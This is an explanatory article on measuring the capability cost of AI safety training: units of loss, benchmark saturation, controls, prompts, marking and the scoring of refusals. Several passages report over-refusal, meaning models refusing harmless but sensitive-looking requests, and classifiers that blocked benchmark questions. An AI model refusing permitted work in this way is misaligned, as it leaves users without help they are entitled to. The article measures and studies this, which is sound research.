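# Measuring the capability cost of AI safety measures on a common scale

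## What a claim of capability cost says

The capability cost of a safety measure, also called the alignment tax or safety tax, is the ability that an AI model loses because its developers applied the measure. A safety measure is any change developers make to a model to improve its safety. In refusal training, for example, they further train a working model on examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal. They may also train a model for confidence calibration, which means that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that users can tell a reliable answer from a guess. An interpretable architecture is a design that lets people trace how a model arrived at its output, which helps them find faults that the answers alone would not reveal. Any of these changes may make the model worse at mathematics, programming or other tasks that the developers did not mean to affect.

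To find out whether this has happened, researchers run the model on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage of items the model solves, and a difference of one in that percentage is a percentage point. The number of items in a point depends on the length of the benchmark. MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems, so one point is five problems. AIME24, from the 2024 round of an American mathematics competition, has 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 points.

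Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that the models being compared all score close to the maximum and the scores barely separate them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which showed high or very high saturation. It also cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Readers told that a safety measure lowered a score by two points therefore often can't tell whether the drop is more than noise.

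### Three kinds of cost

The word "tax" covers more than lost ability. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper on the early assistant model InstructGPT, described an alignment tax as "an additional cost for aligning the model" and warned that techniques with a high tax might not see adoption. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT, divided that cost into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

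- A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, relative to an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and money that go into aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate its outputs. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model underneath it.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned well enough to release. For GPT-3 this took OpenAI about nine months; when Leike wrote, it took about three.

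A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that inserts synthetic data into the text a model first learns from. The paper assesses the tax by implementation complexity as well as lost capability, and cites the fact that the method needs no new algorithm as an advantage.

Here, "capability cost" means only a loss of performance. It matters most in a competitive market, where customers who care about a capability can move to a rival whose model has lost none of it. Leike thinks that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive there. For AI systems that do alignment research and have no customers to lose, a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable, depending on how much work there is to do.

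### The usual definition

Leike's test for a performance tax is a plain comparison: the unaligned model has performance Z on some capability, and the aligned one has less. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) turns the comparison into a subtraction. In simplified notation,

cost = score(model before, D) − score(model after, D),

where D is the suite of benchmarks and "before" and "after" refer to the safety training. A positive result is a loss. The definition is clear and easy to apply, but someone who has only the result lacks most of what they need to interpret it.

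D could be anything. The result also depends on how close the model's original score was to the maximum. If nearly all the items are easy for the model, it can lose a fair amount of ability and still solve them, so the difference in scores will be near zero.

The formula also has no term for how much safety the developers gained. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tracked the cost during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training rewards the kind they prefer. The cost rose as the reward rose, so a researcher could report a smaller cost by stopping training sooner. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, solves this problem by defining capability cost as the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed safety target.

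A claim of capability cost also depends on the test conditions, including the wording of the prompt, the limit on answer length, and the program or model that marks the answers. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) found that the same model's accuracy on the Lambada benchmark varied with the format.

Papers that report a "safety tax" or "safety cost" do not always measure lost capability. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports a "safety tax" of 11.5 points, which is the difference between the rates at which instruction-tuned models refused sensitive questions (23.9%) and benign ones (12.4%). In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) define "Safety Cost" as the usefulness a model loses on requests that look sensitive but are harmless, measured as the share of cases in which a judge finds an unaligned version's answer more helpful. They avoid ordinary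 benchmarks because a mathematics problem rarely triggers a model's safety behaviour, so a fall on such problems reflects side effects of the training, such as forgetting. They also show that a low cost can mislead. For Qwen3-32B, one of their four models, the cost in certain languages was low because the safeguards were failing to engage. Refusing a harmless request harms the user, but refusals and lost ability are different quantities and can change independently.

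### The *Safety Tax* experiment

The best-known measurement of the capability cost in reasoning models is now mainly of historical interest. In March 2025, Huang, Hu and colleagues (*Safety Tax*) took three open models that other groups had trained to reason at length before answering: s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B. They further trained each one on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they built, pairs each harmful request with a refusal and one fixed thought: "I should not answer this question!" SafeChain, from earlier work, has long and varied reasoning about each request.

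For ability they used AIME24, MATH500 and GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level. For safety they put 1,000 harmful prompts to each model and had a moderation model count the harmful answers. These are the results for s1.1-32B, in percent:

| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
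| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

The average score over the three benchmarks fell by 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and by 7.1 with SafeChain. After DirectRefusal, the model scored lower on every benchmark than the ordinary chat model it had started from.

DirectRefusal's capability loss was a little under three times SafeChain's on AIME24 and ten times SafeChain's on MATH500. The average gives the 30 questions of AIME24 the same weight as the 500 of MATH500, although SafeChain's ten-point loss on AIME24 comes to three questions. SafeChain's smaller loss also came with less safety, since it removed only about half as many harmful answers as DirectRefusal.

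Huang and colleagues report only GPQA scores for the other two models. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by one point and LIMO-32B's by eight. It did not make LIMO-32B safer, as the model's harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues concluded that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" in this way of producing models. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and noted that the result might not carry over to reinforcement learning. Later evidence counts against the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable.

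### What later work found

Much of the loss came from the training recipe. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) used the same DirectRefusal data but froze the model's original weights and trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA. Across three reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, safety matched that of full fine-tuning and reasoning stayed close to the original. The 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at programming, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved. LoRA did not work on a model whose main skill was following instructions.

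Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, changed the data instead. They suspected that safety examples in another model's style pull the trained model away from its own way of reasoning, so they first had the model rephrase the examples in its own words. Training s1.1-7B on the original DirectRefusal data cut its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rephrased data cut it only to 48.7%. The average safety rate was slightly lower with the rephrased data, at 96.3% compared with 99.5%. After training on the original data, the model also complied with just under half of a set of harmless but sensitive-looking requests, all of which it had answered before.

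Xie and colleagues also repeated the original test on s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal. The loss on GPQA was about the same, 24.7 points against 23.2, but the loss on MATH500 was 18.2 points, less than half the 42.8 that Huang and colleagues had found. The two teams, which share a member, used the same model, dataset, learning rate and number of passes through the data. Xie and colleagues capped answers at 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and used a language model as the marker. Differences of this sort may explain the gap, but the published details are not enough to tell.

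Other recent papers report almost no loss of capability. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that most losses were within 1% and the worst was 2.67%. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning and removes from each safety update the part that would work against reasoning. Its 7-billion-parameter model rose from 44.0% to 92.8% on average over the safety tests and fell from 65.5% to 64.8% on average over five ability benchmarks. The ability average fell by only 0.7 points even though the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, fell by six. Small gains on three of the other benchmarks offset less than half of that fall, and averaging spread the rest over all five. When the method was applied to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by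 1.3 points.

A safety measure that has not worked can also show a near-zero capability cost. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the original DirectRefusal data with a memory-saving form of LoRA, its average accuracy was 58.0%, compared with 57.8% before training. Its scores on three of the four safety tests did not change, and its score on the fourth was slightly worse.

### Costs below zero

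Sometimes the subtraction gives a negative number because the model scored higher after the safety measure. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* tested models with and without a prompt that cast them as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. With the prompt, small models did worse on programming tests, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did noticeably better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, found the same split for RLHF. Smaller models had "severe" losses in capability, but the two large ones improved on language tests without worked examples and scored about the same when examples were included.

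The essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* builds a general argument on such results. RLHF makes models less toxic, but the leading companies all adopted it, including some with little interest in safety, because it also makes models much better at their tasks. The essay makes a similar case for rewarding each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. If there are safety measures that also improve capability, developers will use them without being persuaded. Leike similarly notes that human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

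A commenter on the essay objected that RLHF rewards both helpful and harmless answers, and the gain may come entirely from the helpful part. If raters rewarded helpfulness alone, the model might do better still, which would mean that harmlessness had a positive cost. The reply defending the essay was that refusals are a small part of what separates GPT-4 from its untuned version. That is surely true, but it does not answer the objection, which concerns how harmlessness training affects the rest. Anthropic's paper reports a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. To separate the two, one would need to compare GPT-4 with a model given the same training minus the harmlessness part, rather than with its base version.

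So negative costs do occur, at least for whole packages of training, and a definition should allow for them. Sun and colleagues' definition does not, because it sets the tax to zero whenever the score rises. If a measure has no effect and scores vary only by chance from test to test, this definition counts the drops as losses and the rises as zero, so the average cost comes out positive even though the true cost is zero.

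Suppose someone wants to choose whichever of two safety measures reduces capability less. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) cut the unsafe answers of a 3-billion-parameter model from 15.4% to 9.9%, while its score on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one problem. Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model lost an average of 0.7 points over five other benchmarks and gained much more on other safety tests. Latif and colleagues list their safety result beside those of three earlier methods but warn that the figures "cannot be compared numerically", because the models, prompts and criteria for a safe answer all differ. The capability figures are hard to compare too, because half a point near the top of one benchmark may be a larger or a smaller loss than 0.7 points averaged over five.

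## Why two percentage points have no fixed size

A model that solved 99% of a benchmark's items before a safety measure and 97% afterwards fails three times as often as it did. A model that goes from 50% to 48% fails only 4% more often. Both lost two percentage points, but it would be odd to assume they lost the same amount of ability.

The usual alternative to points is log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves 90% of items has odds of 9, or nine successes for each failure. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number, and one unit is a logit:

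log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share of items solved. At 50% the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. Here are four drops of two points:

| Drop | Odds before | Odds after | Loss in logits | Increase in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 48% | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 4% |
| 90% to 88% | 9.0 | 7.3 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 97% to 95% | 32.3 | 19.0 | 0.53 | 67% |
| 99% to 97% | 99.0 | 32.3 | 1.12 | 200% |

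For small changes, one percentage point equals about 0.01/(p(1 − p)) logits, where p is the score as a fraction. That is 0.04 logits at a score of 50%, 0.11 at 90% and 0.21 at 95%. The scale is symmetrical around 50%, so a fall from 3% to 1% is 1.12 logits, the same as a fall from 99% to 97%.

Log-odds are useful because they have no upper limit, whereas a model scoring 99% can gain at most one more percentage point, however much better it becomes. But a perfect score has no finite log-odds, and near the top one or two items can change the log-odds a lot. The log-odds of a whole benchmark score are also only a rough measure of ability, because the items differ in difficulty.

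Converting percentage points to logits can change which of two losses is larger. Latif and colleagues report a loss of half a point, which is smaller than the average loss of 0.7 points that Sun and colleagues report, but larger in logits (0.07 against 0.03). The half-point loss amounts to a single mathematics problem, so we can't tell from either unit which safety measure reduced capability more.

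### Floors, ceilings and faulty items

On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing scores about 25%. A model that scores 30% can therefore answer only about 6.7% of the items without guessing. If its score drops to 28%, that share falls to 4%, a loss of two fifths. The drop is 0.10 logits when calculated from the raw scores, but 0.54 logits after correcting for guessing.

Faulty items cause a similar problem at the top of the scale. Suppose that the answer key is wrong for 5% of a benchmark's items, and that a model answers all of them correctly and is marked wrong. Its score cannot exceed 95%. A fall from 94% to 92% looks like a loss of 0.31 logits, but failures on the sound items have tripled, from 1% to 3% of the benchmark, and the loss on those items is 1.12 logits.

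To make that correction, a researcher has to know how many items are faulty, and even the people who run the benchmark may not know. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumes 10% to be conservative. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

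Faulty items matter most for the best models, which have few other failures left. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) scored 103 image-recognition models on 10,980 images. The five most accurate models made between 42% and 48% of their errors on images whose labels reviewers had flagged as wrong. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports a comparable effect in a test of identifying a word's meaning from its context. When experts corrected the labels on 211 items, GPT-5.5 gained 190 marks and lost five. This many labeling errors can determine how the leading systems rank when their scores are within a point of one another.

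A benchmark's ceiling can be higher than 100% minus the share of faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, are broken, yet the best pass rate is 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete solution passes. A model may also have seen the expected answer in training. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) that agreed with wrong labels 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers, as one would expect if it had seen the benchmark. If safety training disrupted a model's recall of memorised wrong answers, its score would fall with no loss of ability.

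Faulty marking can also distort scores. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check apparent errors on six physics benchmarks. One of these, PHYBench, used an automatic marker that gave no credit for correct answers in a different algebraic form. Its original scores were 46.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 39.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 26.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. After the physicists removed flawed questions and replaced the marker, the scores were 89.9%, 87.6% and 90.2%. GPT-5.6-Sol had gone from 20 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.3 points ahead. The new ranking deserves little weight, because the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt, so the removals favoured it, but this bias less easily explains why the gap shrank so much.

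### How quickly benchmarks saturate

This matters more because many measurements on current models fall outside the middle of the range. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the host says that most benchmarks saturate within months and very good ones within a year or two. GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions created in late 2023, lasted longer than most. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, dates its saturation to the winter of 2025.

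The testing company Vals AI no longer runs new models on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA question set. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, the top three models in September 2026 scored between 94.7% and 95.5%, a gap of one or two questions on a 198-question test. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists the later GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose even faster, with the best pass rate going from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Tests of long tasks are also becoming too easy. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), by early 2026 the best models could reliably do all but a dozen or so of the tasks that the evaluation group METR uses to measure how long a task AI can complete.

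*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the study of 60 benchmarks that Ulurmak and Kurban cite. For each benchmark, it divides the gap between the first and fifth models by an estimate of the uncertainty in that gap. A small result means high saturation, and 29 benchmarks reached that level. The criterion is lenient enough that a 500-item benchmark with scores around 90% could count as highly saturated even if the top five models were spread over about five points. The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to the maximum, so a benchmark on which the leading models do equally badly can qualify. The 29 are best read as benchmarks that separate the leading models poorly, whatever the reason.

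Choosing a new benchmark is only a partial remedy. Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference either, although only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions. Benchmarks with more items were less prone to saturation, as were those assembled by experts, though the finding about experts was less certain.

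Developers seem to have noticed this. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) says that the makers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MMLU or MATH500, but adds that companies may omit a benchmark for other reasons, such as cost.

In the *Safety Tax* experiment, s1.1-32B started at 58.6% on GPQA, where a two-point loss equals 0.08 logits. A leading model of late 2026 would start at about 95%, where the same loss equals 0.36 logits.

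A saturated benchmark is still useful for some purposes. Akhtar and colleagues point out that near-perfect scores on a sound test may simply mean that models have mastered the task. A benchmark on which a model scores 95% will also register a collapse to 60%, but small losses are harder to detect. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how easy items stop separating models first, so the share of informative items shrinks as models improve.

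### What survives a change of scale

Points and logits disagree about how large a loss is, but they agree on a good deal else. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave psychologists a way to sort out which conclusions depend on the scale. He classified scales by what one can do to the numbers without spoiling them. Three of his types matter here:

- An ordinal scale gives only an order, as the scale of mineral hardness does. One can replace its numbers with any others that keep the order.
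- On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts at every level, but the zero is arbitrary. Temperature in Celsius is an example. One can multiply every value by a positive constant and add another constant, which is how Celsius becomes Fahrenheit.
- A ratio scale also has a true zero, as length does, so it makes sense to call one value twice another. One can only multiply, as in going from inches to feet.

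*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates the rule that Stevens drew from this: use only statistics that do not depend on which permitted version of the scale one chose. Under this rule, an average is acceptable on an interval scale but not on an ordinal one. Statisticians have long disputed the rule. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complained that people who apply the scheme ignore the classical criticisms of it, and Stevens himself admitted that "illegal" averages often lead to fruitful results. One can lift the ban and still heed its warning that data do not support a conclusion if stretching the scale reverses it and nobody can say which version of the scale is right.

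A benchmark score belongs to two of these types, depending on its use. As a count of solved items it is on a ratio scale, because counting has a true zero and ten lost items are twice five. As a measure of ability it is ordinal at best. A higher score on a sound benchmark indicates a more able model, but nothing in the percentages shows that the step from 50 to 52 equals the step from 97 to 99. (Whether item response theory supplies equal units is a separate and disputed question.)

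Converting points to logits keeps every ranking of scores but may stretch or shrink the gaps between them. A model that scored lower after a safety measure therefore did so on both scales. Two losses also keep their order if they start from the same score on the same benchmark, because the larger drop then includes all of the smaller one. On MATH500, for example, Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-32B's score more than SafeChain did on any scale that keeps the order of scores.

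Much of the apparent difference between MATH500 and AIME24 came from the choice of unit. In percentage points, the gap is tenfold on MATH500 and nearly threefold on AIME24. In logits, it is 5.4-fold on MATH500 and 3.3-fold on AIME24.

Averages across benchmarks are just as fragile. Suppose measure A lowers a model's score from 50% to 44% on one benchmark and leaves it at 99% on another. Measure B leaves the first score alone and lowers the second to 97%. The average loss is three percentage points for A and one for B, so B appears to reduce capability less. In logits, the average loss is 0.12 for A and 0.56 for B, which reverses the ranking. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that leaderboards routinely treat the steps between ratings given by language model judges as equal, which can reverse the direction of an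 estimated effect.

### A cost that both shrinks and grows

The choice of unit can also reverse a trend. Suppose researchers apply the same safety measure to a weak model and a strong one:

| Model | Before | After | Loss in points | Loss in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 46% | 4 | 0.16 |
| Strong | 95% | 93% | 2 | 0.36 |

As models get stronger, the capability cost halves in percentage points but more than doubles in logits. The percentage-point trend alone might lead one to expect the cost to fade away with further progress. Both measurements use the same scores, so more data of the same kind would not settle whether the cost is growing or shrinking.

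Psychologists know this as a problem about interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which people recall less after 20 seconds than after five, and the drop is larger in one condition than in the other. Recall is only an indicator of what the researcher wants to measure, the quality of the stored information. The curve that connects the two is usually unknown, so the larger drop may not mean that people forget faster in that condition. Loftus drew four possible curves. With two of them, people forgot faster in the condition with the larger drop, with another they forgot at the same rate in both conditions, and with the last they forgot more slowly in the condition with the larger drop.

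Loftus argued that if we know only that better memory means better recall, we can interpret an interaction only when it crosses over, meaning that the order of the results in one condition differs from the order in the other. The weak and strong models above both lose points, so they do not cross over, but they would if the weak model lost points and the strong one gained some. Anthropic's early RLHF experiments found a crossover of this kind, since on some tests small models got worse and large ones improved. No order-preserving change of scale can turn a gain into a loss, so that finding does not depend on the unit.

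Discarding saturated benchmarks does not remove the problem. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) point out in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* that researchers tend to recognise trouble at floors and ceilings, but that these are only one form of a more general problem, which arises whenever the measured quantity and the underlying one are not linearly related. On a benchmark, for example, a fall from 50% to 46% is larger in points than a fall from 80% to 77%, but slightly smaller in logits (0.16 against 0.18), and neither model is near the ceiling.

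### When points are the right unit

Wagenmakers and colleagues also give an example from driving, which they credit to Loftus. On a 100 km journey, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. A driver who wants to arrive early should therefore compare the minutes saved, not the increase in speed. Similarly, someone who uses an AI model to get work done could argue for comparing percentage points, because they care about failures and each point is one failure per 100 tasks.

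For some users, two percentage points do have a fixed size. Suppose a company has a model handle 10,000 customer requests a month, and each failure costs £5 to put right. A two-point loss means 200 more failures and £1,000 in extra costs a month, whether the model fell from 99% to 97% or from 50% to 48%. In logits, the first loss is 14 times the second, so logits would be a poor guide to the company's budget. Under Loftus's argument, differences in the success rate can be taken at face value when the quantity of interest is a straight-line function of that rate, as the number of requests handled successfully is.

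The argument holds only if the benchmark samples the work to be done, with each kind of task as common in the test as in the job, and all failures are equally serious.

Widely used benchmarks rarely meet the first condition, because their makers choose questions for difficulty. On GPQA Diamond, PhD-level experts score 65% and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%, according to Artificial Analysis. Nobody's job consists of that mix of questions, so a percentage point on GPQA Diamond doesn't correspond to any known amount of work.

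The second condition fails when tasks depend on one another. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a job right, and the steps succeed or fail independently. Lowering its reliability at each step from 99% to 97% reduces the share of jobs it finishes from 82% to 54%. Lowering it from 50% to 48% makes practically no difference, because the model almost never finishes at either level. The effect of a two-point drop can also depend on users, who may stop checking a model's work once it is reliable enough, so that the remaining failures do more damage.

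Where both conditions hold, points are the better unit, and the company above does not need log-odds. However, its £1,000 figure applies only to those requests. If the company moves the model to harder work, or applies the same safety measure to a stronger model, the loss in points can change even if the loss of ability does not.

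## Setting up the comparison with and without the safety measure

A difference between two scores, whatever their unit, is a capability cost only if the safety measure caused it. Anything else that changed between the two tests, such as the prompt wording or the amount of training, could have caused some or all of the difference.

### Choosing what to compare

The simplest comparison is between one model before and after the safety measure. A different model with the same scores is a poor substitute for the original, as Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) showed in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six copies of a partly trained model with one billion parameters and trained each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or critiques of unsafe answers. All six then went through the same instruction training, after which they scored within about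 a point of one another on capability, instruction following and refusal. They then received identical preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 points in the web-text copy and by 24.0 in the safety-text copy. These figures measure lost refusal, but loss of ability could also depend on a model's earlier training.

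A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of safety data from the effect of further training in general, which can make a model forget things. To separate them, researchers need a control, which is a second copy of the starting model that gets the same amount of training on neutral data. Suppose the starting model scores 80%, the control 77% and the safety-trained model 76%. The whole procedure lowered the score by four points, but the safety content accounts for only one of them. The four-point drop matters to a developer deciding whether to run the procedure, unless the model would get further training anyway, while someone asking whether safety itself conflicts with ability needs the one-point figure.

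The control is only informative if its data resemble the safety data in everything except safety. Xie and colleagues showed how much wording can matter by having a model rephrase safety examples in its own words. On R1-ACT, a dataset with structured reasoning about each request, s1.1-7B lost 36.7 points of average accuracy with the original wording and 15.5 with the rephrased version, at the same average safety rate of 98.4%. On STAR-1, another safety dataset, rephrasing reduced the loss only from 17.1 points to 13.7. A control trained on ordinary web text would not have revealed the effect of wording, and the whole loss might have seemed to come from safety itself. For DirectRefusal, a better control would pair harmless requests with fixed thoughts and answers as short as those in DirectRefusal.

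It is difficult to match the copies exactly. Lu and colleagues gave every copy the same number of tokens, but they had only 219 million tokens of distinct safety text, so they repeated it 2.3 times. The web text contained no repeats, so some of the difference between the copy given safety text and the copy given web text could come from the repetition.

Finished products make much worse comparisons because they differ in more than the safety measure. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) compared refusal training with a newer OpenAI method that rewards the most helpful answer the safety rules allow. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but these models also differ in architecture, training data and overall ability, so they also built two experimental models that differed only in the type of safety training. Only the experimental comparison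 isolates the effect of changing the method. It can't measure the capability cost of either method, because both models had safety training.

### Keeping the test the same

A prompt can affect scores more than many safety measures do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested a Chinese model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For mathematics, CAISI used a prompt from the developer that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on the three mathematics benchmarks, so a five-point drop would at least double its failures. A researcher who used the prompt before adding a safety measure but forgot it afterwards would report a large capability cost even if the measure had no effect.

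NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government bodies, recommends always keeping the marking the same but allows prompts to vary with the purpose of the test. For a capability cost, it can make sense either to give both versions of the model the same prompt or to find the best prompt for each. The same prompt measures the loss to users who keep their existing prompts. The best prompt for each measures the loss in the model's best performance, as long as both versions get equal effort. NAAIMES advises evaluators to tune prompts on items they leave out of the final test.

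Marking both versions by the same rule can still be unfair to one of them. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed the rule a program uses to extract the final answer from a model's text. The model's score for the same text on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If safety training makes a model phrase its answers differently, a strict rule may mark correct answers as wrong, so researchers need to check a sample of marked answers from both versions.

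The limit on answer length can have a similar effect. Under Xie and colleagues' limit of 5,000 tokens, the reasoning model s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, scored 57.4%. The reasoning model may have scored lower because it often ran out of tokens before it answered. If so, safety training that shortened its reasoning could raise its score without making it more capable.

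On tasks that need tools, both versions also need the same token budget and the same scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools. How the model is run also matters. CAISI used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its users. CAISI then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to rule out faults in the set-up.

### Refusals marked as wrong answers

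Most capability benchmarks score a refusal the same as a wrong answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes an extreme case. Anthropic ran classifiers, separate programs that screened each prompt to Claude Fable 5 for topics such as biology and cybersecurity. The system either refused flagged prompts or passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI recorded 93.18% with the older model's answers included and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. The lower score put Fable 5 in 94th place, but that ranking is a poor measure of its scientific knowledge.

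Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to score one run in several ways. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, the run used older models on 23 of 267 tasks because of refusals. The published scores imply 227 successes, 211 of them without the older models.

| Treatment of the 23 tasks | Score | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the older models' work | 85.0% | Success of the combined system |
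| Count them as failures | 79.0% | How often Fable 5.1 finishes a task alone with its safeguards on |
| Leave them out | 86.5% | Success on the tasks it accepted |

Reporting the parts separately keeps all of this information: 79.0% solved alone, 8.6% with a refusal and 12.4% failed without one.

Counting refusals as failures makes sense for measuring what users receive, but the result depends on how many sensitive items the benchmark contains. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded switches to the older model, mostly on science questions, in about 8% of the tasks in its index, whereas Anthropic put the average at under 5% of users' sessions. When Vals AI (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, counting such switches as failures lowered the Terminal-Bench score by 3.4 points and the MMLU Pro score by 0.01.

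Leaving out refusals changes the mix of items being scored. LatchBio, which tests models on biology, found that Fable 5.1's refusals were concentrated in areas such as pathogen biology. Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy items, of which a model solves 90%, and 40 hard ones, of which it solves 40%. Its score is 70%. If a safety measure makes the model refuse 20 of the hard items and changes nothing else, its score on the remaining 80 is 77.5%, so it appears to have improved. Researchers can avoid this by dropping the same 20 items from the earlier results too, which gives 77.5% both times. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, did this when comparing Fable 5 with its rivals. Yuan and colleagues' helpfulness scores are open to the same objection, because they average over safe answers only, and the two models may not have answered the same prompts safely.

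All these methods depend on recognising refusals. *The Alignment Veto* compares refusal rates on sensitive and benign questions, using a language model to judge whether each answer was a refusal. A later check found that 36.5% of the answers labelled as refusals probably weren't. Correcting the labels lowered the average "safety tax" over 26 models only from 7.3 to 6.2 points, but lowered FANAR-1.9B's from 20.5 to 1.9. That model tended to give long, hedged answers that the judge mislabelled as refusals.

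To reduce the effect of safeguards on capability scores, CAISI tested the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 using versions with system-level safeguards disabled. System-level safeguards, such as classifiers, operate around a model, while developers train model-level safeguards into the model itself. CAISI enabled system-level safeguards for its safeguard tests of US models, to match what the public gets. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) follows the same practice. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, model-level safeguards stayed on throughout, so trained refusals could still lower a capability score.

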